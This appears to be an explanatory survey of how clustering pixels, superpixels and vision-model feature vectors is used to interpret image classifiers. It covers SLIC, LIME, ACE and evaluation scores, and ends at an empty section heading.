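# Clustering the pixels and features of vision models into interpretable units

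## What is grouped, and what makes a group interpretable

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a class label, an outline of each object, or a set of numbers for other software to use. The image passes through a stack of layers, each of which represents it as a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, at each position. A feature vector has a few hundred to a few thousand entries, and a person can't tell what it means by reading them.

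Clustering sorts unlabelled items into groups by similarity. It can turn the 196 feature vectors of one photograph, which are unreadable lists of numbers, into perhaps eight coloured areas laid over the picture that a person can name, such as sky, fur or grass. Across the vectors of ten thousand photographs, it can find recurring patterns such as wheels or stripes. Researchers use clustering to outline objects without labelled data and to find out what a model responds to, including cues it was never supposed to rely on.

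### From an image to a grid of vectors

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter in a layer, usually called a channel, produces one number at every position, which is high where the filter's pattern is present and low elsewhere. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on ways of displaying what a network computes, presents these numbers as a cube with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. The values of all channels at one position form a feature vector, and the values of one channel at all positions form a map of where that channel responded.

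The grid gets coarser and the vectors get longer in deeper layers. ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image in stages to grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions a side. Over the same stages, the vectors grow from 256 numbers to 2,048. Neighbouring positions in the last grid are 32 pixels apart in the image, so a cat's ear may have only one vector to itself, or none.

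Vision transformers produce a grid more directly. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and treated each patch the way a language model treats a word. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, but only 196 patches (14 by 14) when P = 16, or 256 (16 by 16) when P = 14. Each 16-pixel patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these values by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length D (768, 1,024 or 1,280 in the three sizes they built) and adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. Later layers update these vectors, or tokens, but the grid stays the same size.

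| Model and layer, 224-pixel image | Grid | Vectors | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first residual stage | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 256 |
| ResNet-50, third residual stage | 14 × 14 | 196 | 1,024 |
| ResNet-50, last residual stage | 7 × 7 | 49 | 2,048 |
| ViT-Base, patch 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 768 |
| DINOv2, small, patch 14 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 384 |
| DINOv2, giant, patch 14 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 1,536 |
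| DINOv3, largest, patch 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 4,096 |

Much of the recent work on clustering starts from DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision transformers that Meta trained without labels. A few of their output vectors don't correspond to any position in the image. One is the class token, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues added to summarize the whole image. The others are register tokens, spare slots that the model can use for internal computation. The largest DINOv3 model has four registers (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*), so at 224 pixels it returns 201 vectors, made up of one class token, four registers and 196 vectors for image positions. Mapping clusters back onto the image requires dropping the first five, which *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), a paper that builds a predictive model on such vectors, calls standard practice.

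Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, argue for grouping whole vectors rather than single numbers, because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, while the pattern across all channels at a position keeps everything the layer holds about that position. They treat a convolutional vector and a transformer token as the same kind of object, so one clustering method works for both architectures. They also warn that every token in a transformer can draw on every other token from the first layer on, so the vector stored at a dog's ear may depend a good deal on pixels at the other end of the image. Colouring in the ear's patch therefore shows where the model stores the vector, which is not always where the evidence came from.

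### Three jobs under one name

Grouping pixels into regions doesn't require a model. Methods typically compare pixels by colour and position, and produce pieces such as superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar pixels. Explanation methods often start from these pieces. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) describes how LIME breaks an image into superpixels or patches and measures how much each one matters to a decision, because people find a score per piece easier to read than a score per pixel. The pieces depend only on the image, so they stay the same if an analyst switches to a different model.

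Grouping the feature vectors of one image also produces regions, which can look like those made by grouping pixels. But these regions are groups of the model's 196 or 256 vectors, so they depend on what the model has encoded. The method works only if patches that show the same thing have similar vectors, which is not always the case. Siméoni and colleagues tested this by picking one patch and colouring every other patch by its cosine similarity to it, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After 200,000 training steps, the maps were smooth and well localised. By 600,000 steps, the model's accuracy at classifying whole images was still rising, but a growing number of irrelevant patches scored high, and no clustering algorithm would have recovered clean regions from those vectors. DINOv3 includes an extra training phase to repair this.

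Region labels also apply only within a single image, so cluster 3 in one photograph has no connection with cluster 3 in the next. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes the same point about groups it builds by factorising one image's activations, since each new image needs its own set.

Grouping feature vectors from many images removes that limit. The analyst pools the vectors (196,000 for a thousand images at 196 each) and clusters them, so a group becomes a concept that can appear in any image, several times or not at all. The groups depend heavily on which vectors go into the pool. Kim and colleagues took only one vector per image, sampled with probability proportional to its contribution to the model's output, and collected 50,000 per layer. They reasoned that uniform sampling would fill the pool with sky and grass. Even a reasonable pool produces groups of very uneven size.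 When *REDI* (2026), a paper on discarding uninformative patches, sorted DINOv3 vectors into 512 "visual words", a few words accounted for a large share of the patches and many appeared rarely, much as words do in text.

Some methods group both pixels and features. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, which first cuts each image into superpixels without using the model, then passes each superpixel through the model and clusters the resulting activations across images. The concepts it finds can therefore only have boundaries that the superpixels captured. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues group channels instead of positions, putting two channels together when both respond most strongly at about the same place across images.

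### What "interpretable" can mean

Papers use "interpretable" for three different properties of a group. The group can be coherent, meaning that a viewer sees what its members have in common. It can match a part or object that somebody has labelled. Or the model can use it, so that changing the group's activity changes the output. Showing each property requires quite different evidence.

A group's coherence depends on whether people see its members as belonging together. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants six image segments at a time and asked which one did not belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts that humans had labelled by hand. When participants described a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. People can therefore recognise that segments belong together without agreeing on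 what the group is.

Measuring interpretability by how well a group matches labels avoids relying on the viewer's taste, but limits the measure to a fixed vocabulary. *Network Dissection* (2017) compares the area where a single channel responds with areas that annotators have marked in the Broden dataset as concepts such as colours, textures, parts and objects. A channel that tracks something sensible scores badly if Broden has no label for it, as the paper points out.

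Testing whether the model uses a group requires an intervention. An analyst can ablate the group (set its activity to zero) or steer with it (add more of it), then watch the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes the limits of each test. If ablation destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary on the images tested, though another feature might compensate on different images. If steering produces the behaviour, the feature can be sufficient in that context, though the intervention may have skipped the computation that normally creates it. An analyst can also intervene on the image. *VisionLogic* (2025), which criticises earlier concept methods for relying on correlations, tests its concepts by blurring parts of the picture, but acknowledges that the model may be reacting to the blur itself.

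A cluster can be coherent and match a human label without being important to the classifier. Nearly every photograph of a police van includes some road, so the asphalt segments form a tight cluster. Anyone can see what they have in common, and a labelled mask for "road" would presumably match them well. But Ghorbani and colleagues found that the lettering "Police" was important to an image classifier's prediction of this class and the asphalt was not. Their score measures how often moving the activations slightly towards a concept raises the class score. An analyst who checked only coherence would have wrongly reported that the model uses asphalt to recognise police vans.

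A cluster can also matter to the model without matching the labelled object. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. Keeping only the clusters that overlapped a labelled ball would have discarded the one that explained the model's behaviour.

A group may also be active for a class but work against it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the deeper half of a vision transformer, ablating the activation patterns associated with a class hurt other classes more than it hurt that class. The paper suggests that these patterns play an inhibitory role, like neurons that carry information about a feature to suppress it. This interpretation is tentative, but the measurement alone is a good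 reason not to assume that a model uses a group to recognize a class just because the group is active for that class.

### Hard and soft assignment

Under hard assignment, each vector belongs to exactly one cluster. With three clusters, a patch in the second has memberships (0, 1, 0). Under soft assignment, the same patch might have (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Some soft methods make the memberships add up to 1, and others only require them to be nonnegative.

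The choice between hard and soft clustering matters most where a patch contains two things. A 16-pixel square on the edge of a cat's ear, for example, will usually contain both ear and background. K-means, the most common clustering algorithm, assigns the whole patch to one group. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) writes both kinds of method as A ≈ UVᵀ, where each row of A is a feature vector, the columns of V are the concepts, and U records how much of each concept goes into each vector. K-means allows a single 1 in each row of U, with zeros elsewhere, while non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a soft method, allows any weights from zero up. On the last layer of a ResNet-50, the relative error in reconstructing the vectors was 0.66 for k-means and 0.57 for NMF. However, k-means was more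 repeatable across subsets of the data, and its output is easier to draw because every patch gets one colour.

### Two scores for comparing groups with labels

Intersection over union (IoU) compares a group with a labelled area by dividing the number of positions in both by the number in at least one. Suppose a cluster covers 30 patches, the area labelled "dog" covers 40, and they share 20. The union is 30 + 40 − 20 = 50, so the IoU is 20/50 = 0.4. IoU ranges from 0 for areas that do not overlap to 1 for identical areas.

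What counts as a good score is a convention, and some conventions are lenient. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the rule in *Network Dissection*, which keeps the top 0.5% of a channel's activations as its mask and calls the channel a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. Two areas of 26 patches each that share only 2 patches reach 2/50 = 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the threshold is surprisingly low and given without justification, and that even in the network rated most interpretable, only a small fraction of channels pass it. *Network Dissection* says that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not its qualitative findings. This supports comparisons between networks, but it gives much less support to the claim that a given channel detects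 lamps, for example.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two complete groupings of the same items, and it ignores what the groups are called. It works on pairs. Take six patches, where the labels put 1, 2 and 3 in one object and 4, 5 and 6 in another, while the clustering returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. There are 15 possible pairs. The labels put 6 of them together, the clustering puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. Random groupings with the same group sizes would share 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs on average, and the index takes the mean of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as its maximum. The ARI is then

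(4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 1.2 / 3.7 ≈ 0.32.

The ARI is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for chance, and negative for worse than chance. The unadjusted Rand index is the fraction of pairs on which the two groupings agree, whether together or apart. It is 10/15, or 0.67, for this clustering, which misplaced one of six patches. The IoU scores are also higher than the ARI, at 3/4 for the larger cluster against its object and 2/3 for the smaller one. The usual ARI needs hard assignments, so soft memberships have to be rounded first. Because the ARI and IoU both compare groups with labels, the asphalt cluster could score very well on either.

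### The order of choices

A clustering analysis starts with deciding what the groups are meant to show. Outlining objects requires regions, which can be checked with IoU or the ARI, while finding out what a classifier relies on requires concepts and an intervention. This purpose determines whether to group pixels or feature vectors, and whether to take them from one image or many. For feature vectors, the next choice is the model and layer, which set limits that later steps can't remove. For example, with 16-pixel patches, no clustering of the raw grid can draw a boundary through the middle of a patch. The next choice is the method, including its assumptions about cluster shape and whether it uses hard or soft assignment, followed by the number of clusters, which many methods need in advance. The last step is to check the groups and repeat the clustering with another random seed or sample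 of images to see whether the same groups come back.

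## Grouping pixels before the model sees them

Perturbation methods explain a classifier's decision by hiding parts of the image and recording how the output changes. They work on any classifier because they need only its inputs and outputs, but they work badly one pixel at a time. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based*, point out that the information in an image lies mostly in relationships between many pixels, so changing one pixel rarely affects the prediction. Testing each pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately would also take 50,176 runs of the model. Perturbation methods therefore divide the image into regions first, often between 20 and 150, then hide or show whole regions and score each one.

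*Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes how LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores superpixels. LIME makes copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels masked, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels were visible, giving more weight to copies with fewer superpixels masked. Each superpixel's score is its coefficient in this linear model.

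Suppose an image has two regions, a dog and a ball. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the whole image, 0.8 with only the dog visible, 0.3 with only the ball, and 0.2 with both masked. The linear model 0.2 + 0.6 × dog + 0.1 × ball fits all four results exactly, so the dog scores 0.6 and the ball 0.1. With 49 regions there are about 563 trillion combinations, so LIME has to sample them, and the fit is only approximate. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026), which uses LIME with up to 150 superpixels per image, notes that the scores are meaningful only if the linear model comes close to the classifier's predictions.

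By default, LIME fills a masked superpixel with its mean colour, and *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) warns that this can undermine the test. A patch of clear sky looks almost the same after the fill, so it would score near zero even if the classifier relied on it.

Region-based attribution first scores each pixel, usually by how strongly the output responds to small changes in it, then gives all the pixels in a region one shared score. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) does this with superpixels.

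### SLIC, step by step

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) makes superpixels with k-means, which alternates between assigning items to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the mean of its items. SLIC represents each pixel as five numbers, three for colour (lightness L and two colour axes, a and b) and two for position. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure.

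The analyst picks the number of centres, k, and SLIC places them on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels. For a 224 by 224 image and k = 49, S = √(50,176/49) = 32 pixels. Each centre then moves to the pixel in the surrounding 3 by 3 block where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't start on an edge.

Next, SLIC assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, but it only considers centres whose surrounding window of 2S by 2S pixels contains that pixel. The window has four times the area of a grid cell, so a pixel gets compared with about four centres instead of 49, and the running time barely depends on k. The distance is

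D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m is the compactness weight. Take a pixel at position (62, 48) with colour (60, 10, 20), and two candidate centres:

| | Position | Colour (L, a, b) | d_s | d_c | D with m = 10 | D with m = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre A | (48, 48) | (52, 16, 20) | 14 | 10 | 10.9 | 20.2 |
| Centre B | (80, 48) | (60, 13, 24) | 18 | 5 | 7.5 | 23.0 |

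For centre A with m = 10, D = √(10² + (14/32)² × 10²) = √119.1 ≈ 10.9. The pixel joins B, which is farther away but closer in colour. Position counts for more as m rises, and the pixel switches to A at m ≈ 24.5, so it belongs to A at m = 40. Raising m makes the superpixels less ragged and more like the starting grid, but they follow colour edges less closely.

SLIC then moves each centre to the mean colour and position of its pixels and repeats both steps until the centres almost stop moving. A cluster can still end up in several pieces, because a pixel can match a centre's colour without touching the rest of its cluster. A final step attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel.

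### Merging, climbing and flooding

The Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher method treats the image as a graph and has no centres. Each pixel starts as its own region, with an edge to each neighbouring pixel whose weight is the difference between the two in colour or brightness. The algorithm goes through the edges from the smallest weight to the largest, and merges the regions A and B at the two ends if the weight is no more than

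min(Int(A) + s/|A|, Int(B) + s/|B|)

where |A| is the number of pixels in A, Int(A) is the largest weight used to build A so far, and s is the scale parameter. Suppose A has 50 pixels and Int(A) = 3, while B has 400 pixels and Int(B) = 4. With s = 100, the two limits are 5 and 4.25, so an edge of weight 4.5 leaves the regions separate. With s = 300 the limits rise to 9 and 4.75, and the same edge merges them. A larger scale therefore gives larger regions, but there is no direct way to ask for 50 of them. Schallner and colleagues describe the results as very irregular in both size and shape.

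Quickshift, LIME's default, uses the same five numbers per pixel as SLIC but finds places where similar pixels are dense. It links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density, and all pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a region. The main parameter is the maximum distance. Links longer than this are removed, so a larger value gives fewer and bigger regions. A second parameter, the kernel size, sets how wide an area counts towards the density. Quickshift has no compactness weight, and its regions are irregular.

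The watershed algorithm treats the strength of colour or brightness changes as height, which turns edges into ridges. The analyst places markers, and the algorithm floods the landscape from each one, taking the lowest neighbouring pixels first, until the floods meet. The number of markers sets the number of regions. Plain watershed tends to produce long, ragged regions because the floods follow the valleys. Compact watershed adds a penalty for distance from the marker and produces small, even regions much like SLIC's.

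### Scoring superpixels against hand-drawn outlines

Boundary recall is the share of boundary pixels in a hand-drawn segmentation that have a superpixel boundary close by. If an outline has 400 boundary pixels and 360 of them have a match, the recall is 0.9. *Superpixels* (Stutz, Hermans and Leibe, 2016) counts a boundary as close by if it is within one pixel on the standard Berkeley photographs, while *Uniform Information Segmentation* (2016) allows two, so their recall figures aren't directly comparable. Recall also rises when a method draws more boundaries, which is why *Superpixel Segmentation* (2024) recommends also reporting precision, the share of superpixel boundaries that match a hand-drawn one.

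Undersegmentation error measures how far superpixels spill across object borders. Stutz and colleagues compare each superpixel with every object it touches and take the smaller of its areas inside and outside that object. They then sum these areas and divide by the number of pixels in the image. A 100-pixel superpixel with 99 pixels on a dog and 1 on grass adds 1 to the sum for each object, or 2 in total. An older version always takes the area outside the object, so the same superpixel adds 1 for the dog and 99 for the grass, or 100 in total. *SEEDS* (2013) reports that a plain rectangular grid beats both SLIC and Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher under the older version. That result is hard to accept as a judgment of the methods, and it shows how much a ranking can depend on the formula.

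Stutz and colleagues ran 28 algorithms on five datasets of outdoor scenes, indoor scenes and people. They tuned each algorithm on separate training images, then averaged its scores over settings from 200 to 5,200 superpixels. The miss rate in the table is one minus boundary recall, and lower is better in every column.

| Method | Average miss rate | Average undersegmentation error | Average rank of 28 |
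|---|---|---|---|
| ETPS (best overall) | 2.05 | 6.07 | 1.0 |
| SLIC | 4.91 | 6.50 | 6.2 |
| Compact watershed | 6.49 | 7.19 | 11.0 |
| Watershed | 6.51 | 7.44 | 12.8 |
| Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher | 8.53 | 8.15 | 19.0 |
| Quickshift | 15.72 | 10.75 | 24.8 |

Quickshift, LIME's default, missed about three times as much boundary as SLIC. It did better on a measure of how much of the image's colour variation the superpixels capture, so it groups similar colours, but its borders often don't match the ones people draw. The ranking may not fully apply to explanations, because LIME usually works with far fewer than 200 regions. The ranking also doesn't show the effect of the compactness weight: more compact superpixels look tidier but usually have lower boundary recall.

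### Changing only the segmentation

Schallner and colleagues tested how the choice of segmentation method affects LIME on a ResNet-50 that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 correctly classified infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection, they compared LIME's top-scoring region with an area they had marked by hand. The mean overlap (IoU) was 0.52 for default quickshift, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for compact watershed.

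These figures are best cases, because the researchers chose each method's parameters to maximise the same overlap. Tuning alone raised quickshift's overlap from 0.52 to 0.89, more than any difference between the tuned methods. The parasites are also small and compact, which suits SLIC and compact watershed. Schallner and colleagues expect the ranking could change for large, uneven features.

Pihlgren and Främling measured whether the scores predict the classifier's behaviour, without using hand-marked areas. They gradually masked each image twice, once starting with the lowest-scoring pixels and once with the highest-scoring, and took the difference in the classifier's average confidence. If the scores are right, confidence should stay high in the first case and fall sharply in the second. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, three convolutional networks, and either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC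 with 49 centres, which gave about the same number of regions.

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised the result for LIME's formula from 15.0% to 17.4%. With SLIC, LIME and three other ways of calculating the scores all gave results between 17.1% and 18.0%. This suggests that the regions deserve at least as much attention as the formula, which papers on explanation methods usually concentrate on. The number of masked copies mattered even more. With random masking, LIME's result rose from 6.8% with 50 copies to 24.1% with 400.

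### Masks from learned segmenters

Superpixel algorithms don't identify objects. A learned segmenter such as Segment Anything (SAM) can outline a whole dog as one region. SAM is a Meta model trained to outline whatever lies at a given point in an image. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces LIME's superpixels with SAM's masks.

SAM's masks must be prepared before LIME can use them, because LIME needs every pixel to belong to exactly one region. *Region-Based Representations Revisited* (2024) notes that SAM can put one pixel in several masks and another in none. Knab and colleagues prompt SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points, discard masks smaller than 500 pixels, and arrange the rest in a tree, with a door's mask under the mask of the car it overlaps. They keep the top level of the tree and assign leftover pixels to the nearest mask. LIME can then run a second time with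 the most important masks split into their parts.

One comparison tested SAM against four superpixel methods on 100 images, with each method adjusted to give a similar number of regions (about 21 on average). Each explanation consisted of up to three top-scoring regions. Masking those regions changed the classifier's answer in 72 images with SAM, 44 with watershed, 43 with Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. SAM's explanations covered slightly more of the image, which may explain a little of the gap.

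The two methods differed much less in the reverse test, where showing the classifier only the top-scoring regions preserved its answer in 77 images with SAM and 79 with watershed. Masking SAM's regions therefore seems more likely to remove everything the classifier can use to recognise an object, but watershed's regions were sufficient on their own about as often.

In a study with 87 participants, people preferred the SAM version, which scored 4.16 out of 5, against 3.25 for the best superpixel method. These scores are evidence that the explanations are readable, but Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. They also found a smaller benefit for models with low-resolution input, and expect SAM to do worse where finding the right regions takes specialist knowledge.

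Scanned documents are one such case. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a ResNet-50 that sorts scans into types such as invoices and budgets. Instead of SAM, they used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. They repeated LIME with different random masks and measured how well the rankings of regions agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.93 for text boxes. LIME's linear model also explained 56% of the variation in the classifier's output with text boxes, compared with 22% with SLIC.

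A plain 4 by 4 grid gave the most stable explanations, scoring 0.98, even though a grid has no relation to the content of the page, so these results don't show that meaningful regions make explanations stable. A finer grid of 30 by 10 cells combined with text boxes scored only 0.62. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of regions, which Telnoff and colleagues did not match across methods. LIME estimates one coefficient per region, so with more regions it has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of masked copies.

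Their more persuasive result concerns the identification codes on many documents in this dataset, which give away the document's type. Earlier studies found that classifiers use this shortcut and lose substantial accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. Choosing the 15 documents by the text-box result biases the comparison somewhat in favor of text boxes, but an analyst who used only SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut in most of them.

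### Regions drawn without the model

The classifier plays no part in drawing any of these regions, so their borders may not match the distinctions it makes. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users correct superpixels by hand, points out that one superpixel can contain parts of different objects. Those parts then get the same score, even if the classifier responds to only one of them. A border can also split a single object. If it runs down the middle of a stop sign that the classifier can recognise from either half, each half gets only part of the credit and the sign looks less important than it is. ACE's concepts inherit these errors. Strongly textured surfaces such as zebra stripes add to them because the colour changes sharply within a single object.

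Learned masks follow the objects that people recognise, so they don't remove the problem. For the classifier that relied on basketball players' jerseys, a mask of the whole player would combine the jersey with the face and arms. Splitting the player into parts could fix this, but only if the segmenter treats the jersey as a part.

The main reply is that independence from the model is useful, because an analyst can score the same 49 regions for two classifiers and compare them region by region. This would be much harder if each classifier had its own regions. The regions are also easier to read than single pixels because, as *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) argues, superpixels are closer to human perception. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* adds a statistical argument. Superpixel algorithms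 use neither the labels nor the network, so the region borders don't depend on randomness in the network's training. Sharing one score across a region also averages out some of the noise in the scores of single pixels.

This is a good reason to use such regions to present and compare explanations, but it doesn't show that they isolate what the classifier uses. The SLIC regions hid the identification codes because they were the wrong size and shape, and running LIME longer on the same regions would not have separated the codes from the paper. Repeating the explanation with a different segmentation, including one with much smaller regions, gives the analyst a better chance of catching this problem, but it needs more masked copies to keep the scores stable.

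## Choosing and preparing the feature vectors

How a clustering method groups feature vectors depends on how it compares them. K-means uses squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between two vectors' entries. Other methods use cosine similarity, which depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. An analyst can change the values of both measures before clustering by choosing another model or layer or by rescaling the vectors' entries.

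### Model and layer

A model's training affects which differences between patches produce large distances between their feature vectors. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) gave one-word labels to channels in CLIP, DINOv2 and two other vision transformers, based on the images that activated each channel most. About a quarter of the labelled channels in CLIP's late layers responded to activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. In DINOv2's late layers, a very high share of channels responded to animals, plants and other natural things.

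That comparison did not include DINOv3, whose vectors are especially similar within a single object or part. Its extra training phase, Gram anchoring, preserves the dot products between pairs of patches in an image. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains that without this phase, patch vectors became more like the class token during long training.

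The choice of layer matters at least as much. In all four models that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, the first layer responded mainly to colours, the middle layers had many channels for textures, and the late layers responded mostly to objects and living things. In one model, the label "green" fitted 19 channels in the first layer. A red car may therefore be closer to a red apple than to a blue car in an early layer, and the reverse may be true in a late one. These findings are only a guide to which layers to try, because the labels describe single channels and clustering compares whole vectors.

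A middle layer can also hold information the last one lacks. In *The Devil Is in the Object Boundary*, Shi and Yang (2024) ran k-means on the second-to-last layer of a convolutional CLIP model and found clusters along the borders between neighbouring objects, such as oranges in a pile. DINO's features gave only the outer edge of the pile. Shi and Yang found this layer after several unsuccessful attempts, so an analyst will probably need to test more than one.

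### Position vectors, pooled vectors and finer grids

An analyst can cluster the vector at each position or first pool several positions by averaging their vectors. Pooling can create a vector that matches nothing in the image. If dog patches have the vector (10, 0) and grass patches (0, 10), a region that is half dog and half grass averages to (5, 5), and k-means may group it with a third kind of patch whose vectors are near (5, 5). Kim and colleagues keep single positions because pooling also discards the location of the evidence. But pooling reduces noise when a region is uniform. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding a marked object or part in a new image, averages the vectors within each cluster before comparing images, which suppresses chance matches between single patches.

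Upsampling estimates vectors on a finer grid so that clusters can follow outlines more closely. Bilinear upsampling makes each new vector a weighted average of its nearest neighbours, which adds no information and can create false groups. Suppose roof patches have the value 0 in some channel, leaves 5 and sky 10. A new vector halfway between roof and sky gets 5, so k-means labels a thin line along the roof's edge as leaves. Clustering the original grid and then enlarging the mask avoids this. Learned upsamplers such as FeatUp and LoftUp use the full-resolution image as a guide, so some of their borders may come from colour edges rather than from the model's features.

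Another option is to run the model on small, enlarged crops. *vividRGB* (Ryo, 2026) used crops as small as a twentieth of the image's shorter side. If that side is 2,048 pixels, a 102-pixel crop is enlarged to 384 pixels, so each 16-pixel patch covers about 4 original pixels across. On 50 ecological images, the cluster borders matched colour edges with average F1 scores of 0.24 to 0.60, depending on image type and crop size, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for DINOv3 on whole images. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The finer grid accounts for some of this gain, and colour edges are not always object borders. Cropping also removes context, so distances between feature vectors depend more on local appearance and less on the patch's role in the scene.

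### Sampling across images

K-means minimises the total squared distance from vectors to their centroids, so the kind of patch that supplies most of the vectors gets most of the centroids. If 60% of the patches are sky, k-means may split the sky into several shades before it separates beaks from wings.

Kim and colleagues reduce this problem with relevance-weighted sampling, which draws one vector per image and favours patches that contribute more to the output. Suppose a photograph has 20 bird patches that each contribute 4 units to the classifier's output, and 176 sky patches that each contribute 0.1. The bird patches contribute 80 of the 97.6 units, so one of them is drawn 82% of the time, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. This helps with features that are small but important. In one of their examples, the concept "red" was crucial for recognising a house finch, although most of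 the picture was grey.

Sampling vectors by their contribution to a class score introduces biases. Cluster sizes no longer reflect how common a pattern is in the images. Finding that the clusters matter to the classifier is also weaker evidence of their importance, because the sampling favoured vectors that did. Any errors in the contribution scores carry over to the pool. Sampling probabilities can't be negative, so evidence against a class has to be handled separately. Taking one vector per image stops near-identical neighbours from filling the pool, but it also removes information about which concepts occur together. A general-purpose model such as DINOv2 has no class scores, so it needs a classifier on top before contributions can be calculated.

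### Centring, scaling and length

Centring subtracts the mean vector of the pool from every vector. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The original similarity was high because the vectors share a large first entry, which centring removes, leaving only the entry in which they differ.

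The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is 2 both before and after centring, because subtracting the same vector from both doesn't change the difference between them. Centring therefore has no effect on ordinary k-means, but it can completely change the result of a method that uses cosine similarity.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measured the effect of centring on DINOv2 features. The mean cosine similarity between pairs of k-means centroids was 0.298 before centring and −0.001 after. The higher value before centring shows that a shared offset made unrelated centroids look similar. Some of the fall is a mathematical consequence of centring, because k vectors of equal length that sum to zero have a mean pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(k − 1), which is close to zero for any large k. The vectors all came from images of rabbits, so the offset may differ in a more varied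 collection.

Standardising goes further and divides each channel by its standard deviation, so that all channels vary by the same amount. Unlike centring, this changes Euclidean distances. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, standardised all 384 channels of small DINO models before running k-means. Brzozowski and Chung object to the practice in language models because it treats the individual channels as special, when they are an arbitrary choice of axes. Without standardising, however, one channel can dominate the distances. Siméoni and colleagues found outliers in single channels while training DINOv3. If two vectors differ by 1 in each of 767 channels and by 30 in one other, that channel accounts for 900 of the 1,667 units of squared distance, or 54%. It seems sensible to centre by default and to standardise only after checking for such channels.

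Length normalisation divides each vector by its length. The squared distance between two normalised vectors is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so k-means then groups vectors by direction. This is useful when length reflects something irrelevant, but it loses useful information when length measures how strongly a feature is present.

The order of centring and normalising also matters. Centring (10, 1) and (10, −1) and then normalising them gives a squared distance of 4, while normalising first gives about 0.04, and centring afterwards doesn't change that. But centring first can amplify noise, because patches near the average have short centred vectors that may be mostly noise, and normalising stretches them to unit length. For example, normalising puts the centred vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) as far apart as (10, 0) and (0, 10).

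### Fewer dimensions

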